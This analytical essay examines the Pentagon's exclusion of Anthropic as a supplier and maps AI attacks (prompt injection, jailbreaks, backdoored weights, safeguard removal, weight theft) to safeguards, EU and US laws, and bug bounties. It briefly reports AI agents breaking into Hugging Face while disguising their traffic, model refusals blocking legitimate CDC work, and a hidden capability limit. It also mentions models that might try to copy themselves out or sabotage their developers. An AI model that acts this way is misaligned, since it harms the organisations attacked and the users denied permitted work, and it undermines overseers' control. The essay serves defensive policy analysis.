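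The two limits that started the dispute were contract terms. According to Lin, Anthropic could not technically enforce them on the Pentagon's systems or see how the Pentagon used Claude. The same weights would have run the same way without the contract, so although the Pentagon could reasonably object to the terms, they were not a fault in the model.

Refusals are a real technical restriction and can do harm. In July, Hugging Face's investigators could not get hosted models to read their attack logs. Lin describes a 2025 case in which the ordinary commercial version of Claude refused some prompts from the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention. Anthropic worked with the agency and its suppliers to fix the problem. The product didn't suit the agency's work, but nothing in the record suggested that the agency suspected malice.

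A refusal can become a hidden change if the supplier conceals it. If Anthropic promised the Pentagon a model without a certain restriction but trained the restriction in anyway, the Pentagon would be planning around an ability the model didn't have, even if the weights were identical to those of a model sold openly with the same refusal. Government lawyers raised this possibility in the California case, arguing that even if Anthropic accepted the Pentagon's terms, it could alter a model "preemptively and surreptitiously" to reflect its own moral and policy judgments.

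### Why a buyer might worry about any supplier

The government's best argument holds even if Anthropic isn't hostile. A commander who plans an operation around a model needs it to work during that operation. If it fails, it makes little difference to the people in danger whether the cause was the supplier's malice, its conscience or a mistake in training. The buyer can't tell from the weights what the model will do, and the supplier trains every new version.

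Thayer (2026) makes a version of this argument for the America First Policy Institute in *AFPI Responds to Federal Court's Ruling*, after filing a brief supporting the government. He writes that a company may criticize the government and turn down its business, but that the Pentagon faces operational uncertainty when a supplier it depends on reserves control over lawful military uses. The government's lawyer, Sharon Swingle, told the appeals court that there was a "very real prospect of new red lines", according to Axios' *Government doubles down on Anthropic blacklisting in court arguments* (2026). A supplier that has announced two missions it won't support might add a third once the military relies on it.

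Michael also said that at a December 2025 meeting, Anthropic's leaders expected the Pentagon to call them in real time for permission to go beyond a limit. If his account is accurate, it is a serious objection to the arrangement, because nobody should have to call a software company for permission during a missile attack.

Research on backdoors supports the worry about hidden changes, since auditors often miss backdoors that researchers plant. Anthropic gave the worry further support a few months after the Pentagon's action in March, when it placed a hidden limit on Fable 5 that it has since dropped. The limit applied to a commercial service and came too late to justify the Pentagon's action, but it showed that a well-meaning supplier can quietly make its product less useful for work it thinks dangerous.

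The Pentagon can stop buying Claude directly and still depend on it through a contractor's product, perhaps without knowing. Cursor's customers depended on Moonshot's model in the same way.

### What the evidence showed

The evidence in the California case undercut the fear that Anthropic could switch Claude off during an operation. Anthropic submitted a declaration that it cannot access, alter or shut down a model once the Pentagon has deployed it. A deployed model is static and can be changed only by replacing it with a newly trained one, which the Pentagon and its cloud providers test before approving it for use. Anthropic had an interest in making these claims, but the government offered nothing to rebut them. Lin wrote that the government had backed away from its claim about backdoor access and had conceded that Claude was no riskier than any other "black box" model.

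The remaining risk is in the next version of the model, and it is real. Michael's memo did not explain why the Pentagon's tests would be inadequate. They might well be, because any test can miss a rare trigger. But that is also true for models from OpenAI, Google or any other supplier, so it is a reason for controls on all of them and doesn't explain why the Pentagon singled out Anthropic.

Lin concluded that Anthropic's public criticism of the Pentagon set it apart, and found that the government had unconstitutionally retaliated against the company for that criticism. In his memo, Michael attributed the growing risk partly to Anthropic's "increasingly hostile manner through the press". Hegseth announced the designation on social media the day after Amodei published a statement refusing his demand, and accused the company of "arrogance and betrayal".

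The Pentagon's other actions were also hard to reconcile with a fear of sabotage. Hegseth had threatened, as an alternative, to use the Defense Production Act to make Anthropic supply Claude without the limits, which would have treated the product as essential. On March 4, the day after the designation, Michael wrote to Amodei in an email about new contract language, "I think we are very close here." Government agencies later worked with Anthropic on its Mythos model.

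The D.C. Circuit rejected the retaliation claim. It held that the Pentagon acted because Anthropic refused a contract term the department considered essential, not because of the company's views on regulating AI. It also found that Anthropic had received prompt notice and a fair chance to respond.

Lin's finding makes the designation poor evidence that the Pentagon's experts had discovered something wrong with Claude. The D.C. Circuit's ruling isn't evidence of that either, because the majority read the law as allowing the exclusion without a finding that Anthropic had tampered with anything or meant to. Lin's finding doesn't show that dependence on a supplier is safe, though, since officials acting from bad motives can still point to a genuine risk.

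### Controls that fit a supplier's power

A buyer can limit what a supplier can do to it, whatever the supplier intends, and it helps greatly if the supplier doesn't run the model. The Pentagon received Claude through cloud providers and contractors, and Anthropic's role ended with delivery.

The buyer can then insist on a fixed version. The buyer records the hash of the approved weights, or has the cloud provider do so, and checks regularly that the same files are running. Model signing would not be enough, because the supplier would sign its own altered version. A fixed version protects against later changes but not against something already in the weights. A buyer that keeps the same version for two years also forgoes any improvements made in that time, such as better resistance to prompt injection.

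The buyer should decide when to install an update. It can run the new model alongside the old one, compare their answers on its own tasks, and keep the old version in case it needs to switch back. The contract could require the supplier to disclose any new refusals and to let the buyer keep using the approved version for a set period if the buyer and supplier have a dispute. That would address much of the concern about new red lines.

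Acceptance tests are good at finding ordinary refusals but much worse at finding a hidden trigger. If a model refuses one legitimate task in 500, a test of 1,000 such tasks has about an 86% chance of producing at least one refusal.

Of these safeguards, only a second supplier helps when the first refuses to renew a contract. Hegseth told Anthropic that the Pentagon had many other vendors. But another vendor would be of little use in an emergency unless the Pentagon had already connected the vendor's model to its systems, tested it on the same tasks and trained people to use it.

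| Measure | Hidden change | Trained refusal | Contractual limit |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fixed version | Stops later changes | Stops new refusals | No effect |
| Buyer approval of updates | Keeps untested versions out | Keeps untested versions out | No effect |
| Acceptance tests | Can miss a rare trigger | Find most common refusals | No effect |
| Second supplier | A replacement once someone notices | A replacement | A replacement |
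| Exclusion | Ends exposure to this supplier | Ends exposure to this supplier | Ends the dispute |

Exclusion works against all three problems and also covers contractors. But the Pentagon still wants AI, so it has to replace Claude with another model whose weights it can't read, from another company that will train the next version. It therefore still needs the other four measures. It also loses a product whose capabilities Hegseth had called "exquisite".

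Section 4713 requires an agency head to determine in writing that "less intrusive measures are not reasonably available". Anthropic's *Brief of Petitioner* (2026) argued that Hegseth had failed to consider operational controls and narrower limits on purchasing. The company's lawyer told the judges that the Pentagon could simply have stopped doing business with it. According to Axios, Swingle answered that the Pentagon had to act quickly. That is hard to reconcile with the plan to keep using Claude for up to six months while removing it. Lin found no discussion of alternatives in the record of the California case, only repeated statements that none were available. The government told her that refusing to buy from Anthropic would not address its role as a subcontractor. That is a fair point, but she noted that Michael's memo had not mentioned it and that ordinary procurement rules can also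 restrict subcontractors.

Excluding a supplier would be easier to defend if it refused to allow fixed versions and independent tests, or if someone caught it making a secret change. Exclusion could also make sense for a weapon in which one failure would be disastrous, if another supplier's model was just as good. In that case, the Pentagon can choose the other model through an ordinary purchasing decision, without calling the losing company a threat to national security.

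### The request for a rehearing

On October 13 Anthropic asked the three judges, or the full D.C. Circuit, to rehear the case. In its petition, Anthropic argues that the ruling gives the secretary "virtually unchecked power" over contractors without any evidence of hostility or bad motive, according to Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Seeks D.C. Circuit Rehearing on Pentagon Label* (2026). The company also cites the conflict with Lin's decision, although she applied a law with a narrower definition.

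The request was still pending on November 20, when Morse (2026), in *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic's Case Next?*, predicted that the full court would probably take the case, citing three major cases since 2018 in which it had reversed rulings that favored the executive branch. If the full court adopted Henderson's reading, the Pentagon could still refuse to buy Claude and demand control over updates. But it would need evidence of a risk of deliberate subversion to exclude a supplier under § 4713, and an open disagreement over contract terms does not provide that evidence.

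## Which laws and safeguards address which attacks

Excluding a supplier, as the Pentagon did with Anthropic and several governments have done with DeepSeek, protects a buyer only from that supplier. Outsiders can still attack whatever model the buyer uses instead, and the right defense depends on the method of attack.

| Attack | Best available safeguard | Often proposed, but won't stop it | Who must act | How to measure success |
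|---|---|---|---|---|
| Break-in | Updated software, short-lived keys, limited access | Better refusal training | Whoever runs the servers | Known flaws still open; time taken to remove an intruder |
| Weight theft | Few people with access, limits on outgoing data | Model signing | The developer | Whether hired attackers of a stated strength can get the weights out |
| Hostile code in files | Safe formats, isolated machines, a delay before installing new versions | Tests of the model's answers | Sharing sites and users | Share of planted malicious files caught, and false alarms |
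| Altered weights | Control over training, comparison of hashes, audits | Malware scans | The developer, then the buyer | Share of planted backdoors found, and false alarms |
| Jailbreak | Filters and account monitoring | Encrypting the weights | The company hosting the model | Effort needed to find a reliable jailbreak; harmless requests blocked |
| Prompt injection | Limits on what the agent can do | An instruction to ignore hostile text | The company deploying the agent | Harm a hijacked agent could do; success rate over many tries |
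| Safeguard removal | Worst-case tests before release, and withholding models that fail | Training refusals to survive | The developer before release, possible targets afterwards | What the model can do without refusals |

Some of these safeguards are much stronger than others. Requiring a password fixes an open database, while filters only make jailbreaks slower and more expensive to find. Once a developer publishes a model's weights, nothing reliably stops people from removing the model's refusals.

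Most of the measures in the third column help against a different attack. For example, encrypting the weights helps prevent theft but doesn't stop jailbreaking, which requires no access to the weights. Training models to keep refusing under attack does address the right problem, but it has so far failed against determined attackers.

Success is harder to measure for a model than for a server because a model's failure rate depends on how hard someone tries to make it fail. *The Eticas AI Risk Taxonomy* (Galdon Clavell, Accuosto and Gohar, 2026) illustrates this with published results for an early version of GPT-4. Testers put email addresses in the model's input, then tried to get the model to reveal them. It revealed none when they simply asked, 51% when they included one example of a model giving an address away, and 84% when they included three.

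Reporting only the average of those results, 45%, would hide that the model resists low-effort attacks but fails badly under slight pressure. Galdon Clavell and colleagues, who are professional AI auditors, therefore grade a system by its worst result. That makes sense for security because an attacker can choose the method that works best.

### What the main rules cover

| Rule | Attacks it addresses | Main gaps | Dates |
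|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act, Article 15 | Altered weights, prompt injection and break-ins, in high-risk systems | All other systems | December 2027 or August 2028 |
| EU AI Act, Article 55, with the code of practice | Break-ins, weight theft, jailbreaks and safeguard removal, for the most capable models | Everyday prompt injection; altered copies of published models | In force since August 2025, enforceable since August 2026 |
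| California's SB 53 | Theft and alteration of unreleased weights; catastrophic misuse | Reports of break-ins that injure nobody; everyday prompt injection | In force since January 2026 |
| New York's RAISE Act | Much the same as SB 53 | Much the same as SB 53 | January 2027 |
| White House accord | Depends on standards still to come | Depends on the same standards | Auditors by December 31, 2026; standards by January 31, 2027 |

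None of these rules deals mainly with hostile code in model files. The EU's Cyber Resilience Act (*Regulation (EU) 2024/2847*, 2024) comes closer because it sets security requirements for products with digital elements, including software. According to Cyber Exchange's *From Across the Channel*, manufacturers must address vulnerabilities throughout a product's life. Their reporting duties began on September 11, 2026, and the main requirements apply from December 11, 2027. But someone who uploads a fake privacy filter to steal passwords will not follow product rules, so sharing sites still have to look for such files.

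### Article 15 and its new dates

Article 15 has the most complete list of attacks. The European Commission's *Article 15* page lists poisoned training data, poisoned model components, inputs designed to make a model err, and attacks on confidentiality. Systems must also resist "unauthorised third parties" who exploit weaknesses to change a system's use or output. That description fits someone who hides instructions in a job application to fool a hiring system, but it may not fit a jailbreaker, who could be an authorised customer.

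Article 15 covers only high-risk systems, such as those used in hiring, education, credit and law enforcement, or as safety parts of certain regulated products. The travel agency's chat assistant is unlikely to be one, so Article 15 would not require the agency to limit its refund tool. The hospital's summarizing model might be covered if it counted as a medical device that needs outside assessment. If it counted as office software, Article 15 might not apply, even though the missing allergies could be just as dangerous.

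The European Union's rules for high-risk AI systems do not apply yet. In July 2026, *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), known as the Digital Omnibus on AI, postponed them, mainly because the technical standards were late. Cooley's *Digital AI Omnibus Delays Key Deadlines, Introduces New Rules* gives the new dates as December 2, 2027, for stand-alone systems such as hiring software, and August 2, 2028, for AI in regulated products such as medical devices.

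Those standards matter because Article 15 requires only an "appropriate" level of cybersecurity, and a company can't easily tell whether it has met that requirement without an agreed test. *Robustness and Cybersecurity in the EU Artificial Intelligence Act* (Nolte et al.) identifies shortcomings in both Article 15 and Article 55. Its legal analysis is meant to help the people writing standards and benchmarks.

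The Omnibus did not change the wording of Article 15 but gave some companies another way to comply. A high-risk product that meets certain conditions in the Cyber Resilience Act now counts as meeting Article 15's cybersecurity requirements. Those conditions include showing the level of protection required by Article 15, so a manufacturer can combine the paperwork but must still address data poisoning.

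### Safety and security in the EU code

The EU AI Act's *Article 55* applies to general-purpose models with "systemic risk", roughly the most capable ones. Their developers must test them against attacks, reduce the risks, report serious incidents, and protect the models and their physical infrastructure. The Omnibus did not change these duties. The Commission has been able to enforce them since August 2, 2026, by requesting information, demanding access to models or ordering recalls, according to ArtificialIntelligenceAct.eu's *Overview of the Code of Practice* (2025).

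The preamble to the EU AI Act groups jailbreaks with model theft. The European Commission's *Recital 115* page lists "circumvention of safety measures" under cybersecurity, next to unauthorized access and model theft. The EU AI Office's *Code of Practice* (2025) covers jailbreaks and theft separately. Developers can follow the code voluntarily to show that they comply with Article 55 of the act.

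Under Commitment 5 of the code, which covers safety, developers promise safeguards that can withstand jailbreaks and "fine-tuning attacks", taking into account how they release the model. They also promise to give their testers the version with the fewest safeguards and to match the skill of likely misusers in testing. For an open-weight model, such testing comes close to the worst-case test that OpenAI ran before publishing gpt-oss.

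Under Commitment 6 of the code, developers promise to guard against unauthorized release, access and theft, with measures such as encrypted storage, a register of every copy of the weights, and limits on outgoing data. They have to plan for both insiders and outside attackers. The outside attackers are assumed to be comparable to ten professionals with several months and up to €1 million, which is close to RAND's third level. The possible insiders include AI models, so developers also have to isolate a model that might try to copy itself out or sabotage their work.

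This division fits the attacks well, except for an exemption in Commitment 6. The commitment doesn't cover any model less capable than one the public can already download, and it stops applying once the developer publishes the weights. The exemption makes sense for theft, because a thief gains little from stealing a model worse than a free one, but it makes much less sense for tampering. If a bank uses an exempt model to review loans, a backdoor in that model can do just as much damage whether or not a better model is available for free.

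Checking training data for signs of tampering is part of Commitment 6, so the code does not require it of exempt developers. More closed models will become exempt if open-weight ones improve faster. Article 55 still requires adequate cybersecurity, which gives the AI Office some grounds to object. A better code would end the duty to keep weights secret once secrecy no longer helps, but keep the duty to protect them from unauthorized changes for as long as the developer supplies the model.

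The code also does little about everyday prompt injection. It names four systemic risks that developers must always consider: weapons of mass destruction, loss of control, large-scale hacking, and harmful manipulation. An attack that tricks an assistant into forwarding one company's contracts doesn't clearly fall under any of them.

### A ban that depends on safeguards

Another EU rule addresses jailbreaks more directly, though only for one kind of harm. Since December 2, 2026, the AI Act has banned AI systems that make child sexual abuse material or realistic sexual images of identifiable people without their consent. The ban covers systems built for that purpose. It also covers systems that foreseeably and repeatedly produce such material "without requiring significant technical modification", if their providers have not taken reasonable precautions.

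The preamble to the Omnibus suggests refusal training, filters and abuse detection as precautions, and says providers should respond when people report ways around them. Providers have to anticipate jailbreaks, because a cleverly worded request is not a technical modification.

Safeguard removal is a harder case because it modifies the model, but free programs make the edit easy for language models. If courts consider the change insignificant, publishers of some open-weight models would have to prevent an edit that nobody knows how to prevent. If they consider it significant, a publisher could escape responsibility for changes that many users can easily make. The preamble says corrections should take open-source release into account but doesn't settle the question. In either case, a company that removes a model's safeguards to make such images is itself breaking the ban.

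### Would California hear about a large break-in?

SB 53, which Governor Gavin Newsom signed in September 2025, applies to developers of the most powerful models, which it calls frontier models. The largest developers must publish how they manage catastrophic risks and how they protect unreleased weights from theft and unauthorized changes. These requirements address two rows of the first table by making companies describe their own defenses, but they don't set a minimum standard.

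Developers must also report "critical safety incidents" to the state's Office of Emergency Services, as Goodwin's *California Moves to Regulate Frontier AI With a Focus on Catastrophic Risk* (2025) explains. Suppose an intruder spends three weeks in a developer's network, copies all the weights of its best model and takes ten million customer conversations. Nobody is hurt. An analysis by the California State Assembly sets out the definition, which has four parts:

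1. **Unauthorized access to, modification of or copying of a frontier model's weights that results in death or bodily injury.** The intruder copied the weights, but nobody was injured.
2. **Harm from a catastrophic risk.** This means more than 50 people killed or seriously injured, or more than $1 billion in property damage, in a single incident, according to *California's SB-53 Passes the Legislature*. The model must also have contributed in a specified way, for instance by helping to make a weapon. The theft alone doesn't qualify, and a fall in the developer's share price doesn't count as property damage.
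3. **Loss of control of a frontier model that causes death or bodily injury.** The intruder was a person, and there was no injury.
4. **A model that deceives its developer to get around controls, in a way that shows a materially greater catastrophic risk.** No model deceived anyone here.

The developer would therefore not have to report the break-in under SB 53. In the statutory text from the Emerging Technology Observatory's *California SB 53* (2025), the injury condition follows the whole list of access, modification and copying, so the natural reading applies it to all three. Davis Wright Tremaine's *California Enacts AI Frontier Model Disclosure Law* (2025) summarizes the condition the same way. If it applied only to copying, any unauthorized access would count as a reportable incident.

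If somebody used the stolen model a year later and a person died as a result, the developer would then normally have 15 days to report, or 24 hours in some urgent cases, as the law firm ZwillGen notes. By that time the thief could have passed the weights to many others, and the state would have lost the chance to warn likely targets.

The EU code would produce a report much sooner. Developers who sign it promise to report a serious cybersecurity breach involving their model within five days of learning of the model's involvement. Copying the weights counts as such a breach, even if no one is injured. If the intruder had taken only the conversations, the code might not apply, because the model would have played no part in the breach. The EU's data protection law would then be more relevant.

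SB 53 also fits the Hugging Face intrusion poorly. OpenAI's agents broke into another company, but nobody was injured and there is no sign of $1 billion in damage. The fourth part of the definition might apply because the agents disguised much of their traffic, but OpenAI could argue that the agents were hiding their traffic from Hugging Face, not from OpenAI. California's suit against OpenAI relies on older laws about unfair competition and public nuisance, which have no such injury threshold.

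California could require a confidential report whenever someone copies or alters a frontier model's weights without permission, and keep the injury condition for access alone. This would cover the events most worth knowing about early. It would also add few reports, because known leaks of a leading model's weights are rare, and RAND counted two at most. The legislature had a reason to set a high bar, since requiring a report of every suspicious login would overwhelm the state with trivial cases. Keeping the injury condition for access would still prevent that.

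### New York's RAISE Act

The version of the RAISE Act that New York's legislature passed in June 2025 would have made a theft of model weights reportable, even if no one was injured, when it provided evidence of an increased risk of critical harm. Governor Kathy Hochul signed the act that December after agreeing on amendments that brought it much closer to California's law.

Her office announced that developers would have to report incidents within 72 hours, compared with 15 days in California, and that a new office in the state's Department of Financial Services would oversee the developers. The act takes effect on January 1, 2027. The shorter deadline helps only when an event meets the act's definition of an incident, and because the amended act largely follows SB 53, the theft in the example would probably go unreported in New York too. The act's original wording was better on this point.

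### Reporting a software flaw and reporting a jailbreak

Someone who finds a flaw in an inference engine normally tells its developers privately. The flaw gets a public identifier, called a CVE number, and the developers release a corrected version. Every company using the engine can then check which version it runs and install the update. The process can fail, especially when companies don't update, but everyone knows which flaw is meant and what counts as fixing it.

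It is rarely clear exactly which prompts and models a jailbreak affects. It may work in only some attempts, and after the developer trains the model to refuse the original prompt, a small change in wording can make it work again. It may also work on other companies' models, as a single template did in Gray Swan's competition. One developer's fix doesn't protect those other models, and publishing the details could expose all of them. The fix may be a stricter filter, which also blocks some honest users and can't be added to downloaded copies of an open-weight model.

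Prompt injection can exploit a flaw in a particular product, but it also relies on the general tendency of language models to confuse outside text with instructions. In 2025, researchers at Aim Security found that an outsider could send an email that made Microsoft 365 Copilot leak a company's internal data. Microsoft fixed the flaw, CVE-2025-32711, on its own servers. A CVE number works well for a specific flaw like this one but badly for the general weakness, which language models still have.

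### Security bounties and safety bounties

Google started a separate reward program for finding AI flaws in October 2025, with payments of up to $30,000. It pays for attacks that make a Google product take unauthorized actions or leak private data, but not for jailbreaks that only produce forbidden content. Google asks people to report these jailbreaks through the product, which records the model version and the conversation.

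OpenAI's original bug bounty covers ordinary security flaws. It has paid for certain jailbreaks separately, offering $25,000 in 2025 for one that got its ChatGPT agent to answer ten dangerous biology questions. In March 2026 it added a safety bounty that includes prompt injection against its agents, if the attack works at least half the time. Anthropic also handles security flaws and jailbreaks separately. Cathedral worked under its program for security flaws, and another program offered up to $25,000 in 2025 for jailbreaks that defeated Anthropic's filters on weapons questions.

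Google's approach fits prompt injection best because Google judges an attack by what the attacker can do to a victim. OpenAI's threshold makes reports easier to confirm, but it excludes some serious attacks. A hostile email that hijacks an agent one time in ten is almost certain to work at least once in 50 independent tries. A company could accept reports of unreliable attacks but pay less for them.

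Jailbreaks deserve separate programs because the company has to judge how dangerous the model's answer is, which often takes a biologist or weapons expert instead of a security engineer. But someone who finds a flaw may not know where to send it. For example, a hidden instruction that gets past a model's refusals and then steals a file could belong in either program. Companies can solve this by accepting all reports at one address and sorting them internally.

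### Proposals for shared disclosure

Separate bounties also leave nobody responsible for warning other developers. To remedy this, Longpre, Klyman and colleagues (*In-House Evaluation Is Not Enough*, 2025) proposed a standard form for reporting flaws in AI systems, legal protection for researchers who follow agreed rules, and a center that would pass each report to all the companies it might affect. They used "flaw" to include harmful behavior as well as security holes.

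Legal protection for researchers has improved somewhat. In January 2026 HackerOne, which runs bug bounty programs for many companies, published standard wording that companies can adopt to promise not to take legal action over good-faith AI research. The dispute between Anthropic and Cathedral suggests that such promises also need precise rules on how far a researcher may go and what to disclose.

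A shared center would also need a way to decide which jailbreaks are urgent. Anthropic's 2026 proposal to rate them partly by how much they add to an attacker's abilities could help. Without such a scale, the center might send developers thousands of prompts that produce rude jokes along with a few that give real help with a weapon. The center would also be an attractive target, because anyone who broke in would get working jailbreaks for many models. It should delete the working prompts once the affected companies have them, and keep only a general description.

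### The White House accord

The federal government has so far relied on voluntary commitments. On September 29, 2026, President Trump and AI companies signed a set of them called the White House Accord on Super Intelligence. The administration now uses "Super Intelligence" for AI in general, according to Arnold & Porter's *What's In A Name?* (2026), so the accord isn't limited to hypothetical machines smarter than people.

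Reuters' *Trump's AI task force sets deadline for external auditor* (2026) reports that Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and SpaceX have agreed to form internal safety teams and hire outside auditors by December 31. Minimum standards for internal controls are due by January 31, 2027, a month after the hiring deadline. The companies may therefore choose auditors who are good at testing refusals and later find that they need auditors who can inspect servers.

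Until the standards appear, nobody can say which rows of the first table the accord covers. Auditors could help most with break-ins, weight theft and altered weights, because outsiders can't inspect a company's servers, staff permissions or training records. They would help less with jailbreaks, which anyone with an account can look for. The accord can't do much about hostile files on Hugging Face or weak limits on a travel agency's assistant, since neither company is among the six. It also doesn't bind the Chinese developers who publish many of the best open-weight models.

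### One framework or separate duties

Chang and colleagues argue for a single framework covering all of these attacks because attackers combine methods. In their example, an attacker uses prompt injection to get past content filters while also stealing private training data. A company with separate content and data teams might see two minor problems and miss the attack. OpenAI had a similar problem before the Hugging Face intrusion, when different staff noticed different warning signs and nobody connected them.

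The same people often have to handle several of these attacks. A small hospital may have two or three IT staff, who can't run separate programs for servers, model files and prompt injection. Some safeguards also help against more than one attack. As Rescorla notes, the current best practice for agents is to assume that the model will misbehave and to limit the damage. If an agent doesn't have permission to delete messages, a prompt injection, a backdoor or a mistake can't cause it to delete them.

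Simpler law would also help. Galdon Clavell and colleagues cite a count of at least 74 classifications of AI risk, which makes audits hard to compare. Huwyler describes a "language barrier" between engineers, who talk about particular attacks, and lawyers and directors, who want to know about fines and losses. A shared vocabulary would let a company test once and use the result for several regulators.

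However, the duties can differ even where the terms are shared. A duty has to specify what a particular company must do, and that differs in almost every row of the first table. If a law required only "adequate AI security", a developer could spend its whole budget on jailbreak filters and claim to comply while leaving its database open. A regulator would then have to argue about what "adequate" meant, whereas it could act much faster on a specific rule against leaving customer data without a password.

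A rule that covers several threats can also set conditions that don't fit all of them. For example, SB 53's injury condition suits loss of control better than theft, and the EU code's exemption suits theft better than tampering.

A single framework works better for detecting and responding to attacks. One team should see all the warning signs, and companies should be able to send one report that reaches every regulator concerned. Separate duties work better for prevention, testing and legal responsibility, because different people have to act and the criteria for success differ. The EU has partly combined the two approaches by letting manufacturers use one assessment for the Cyber Resilience Act and Article 15 while still requiring protection against attacks specific to AI.

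The accord's standards could do the same. One auditor could examine a whole company but give a separate result for each attack. A developer that did well on six of the seven attacks and badly on weight theft would then have to improve its defenses against weight theft, and could not advertise an overall score of 86%.
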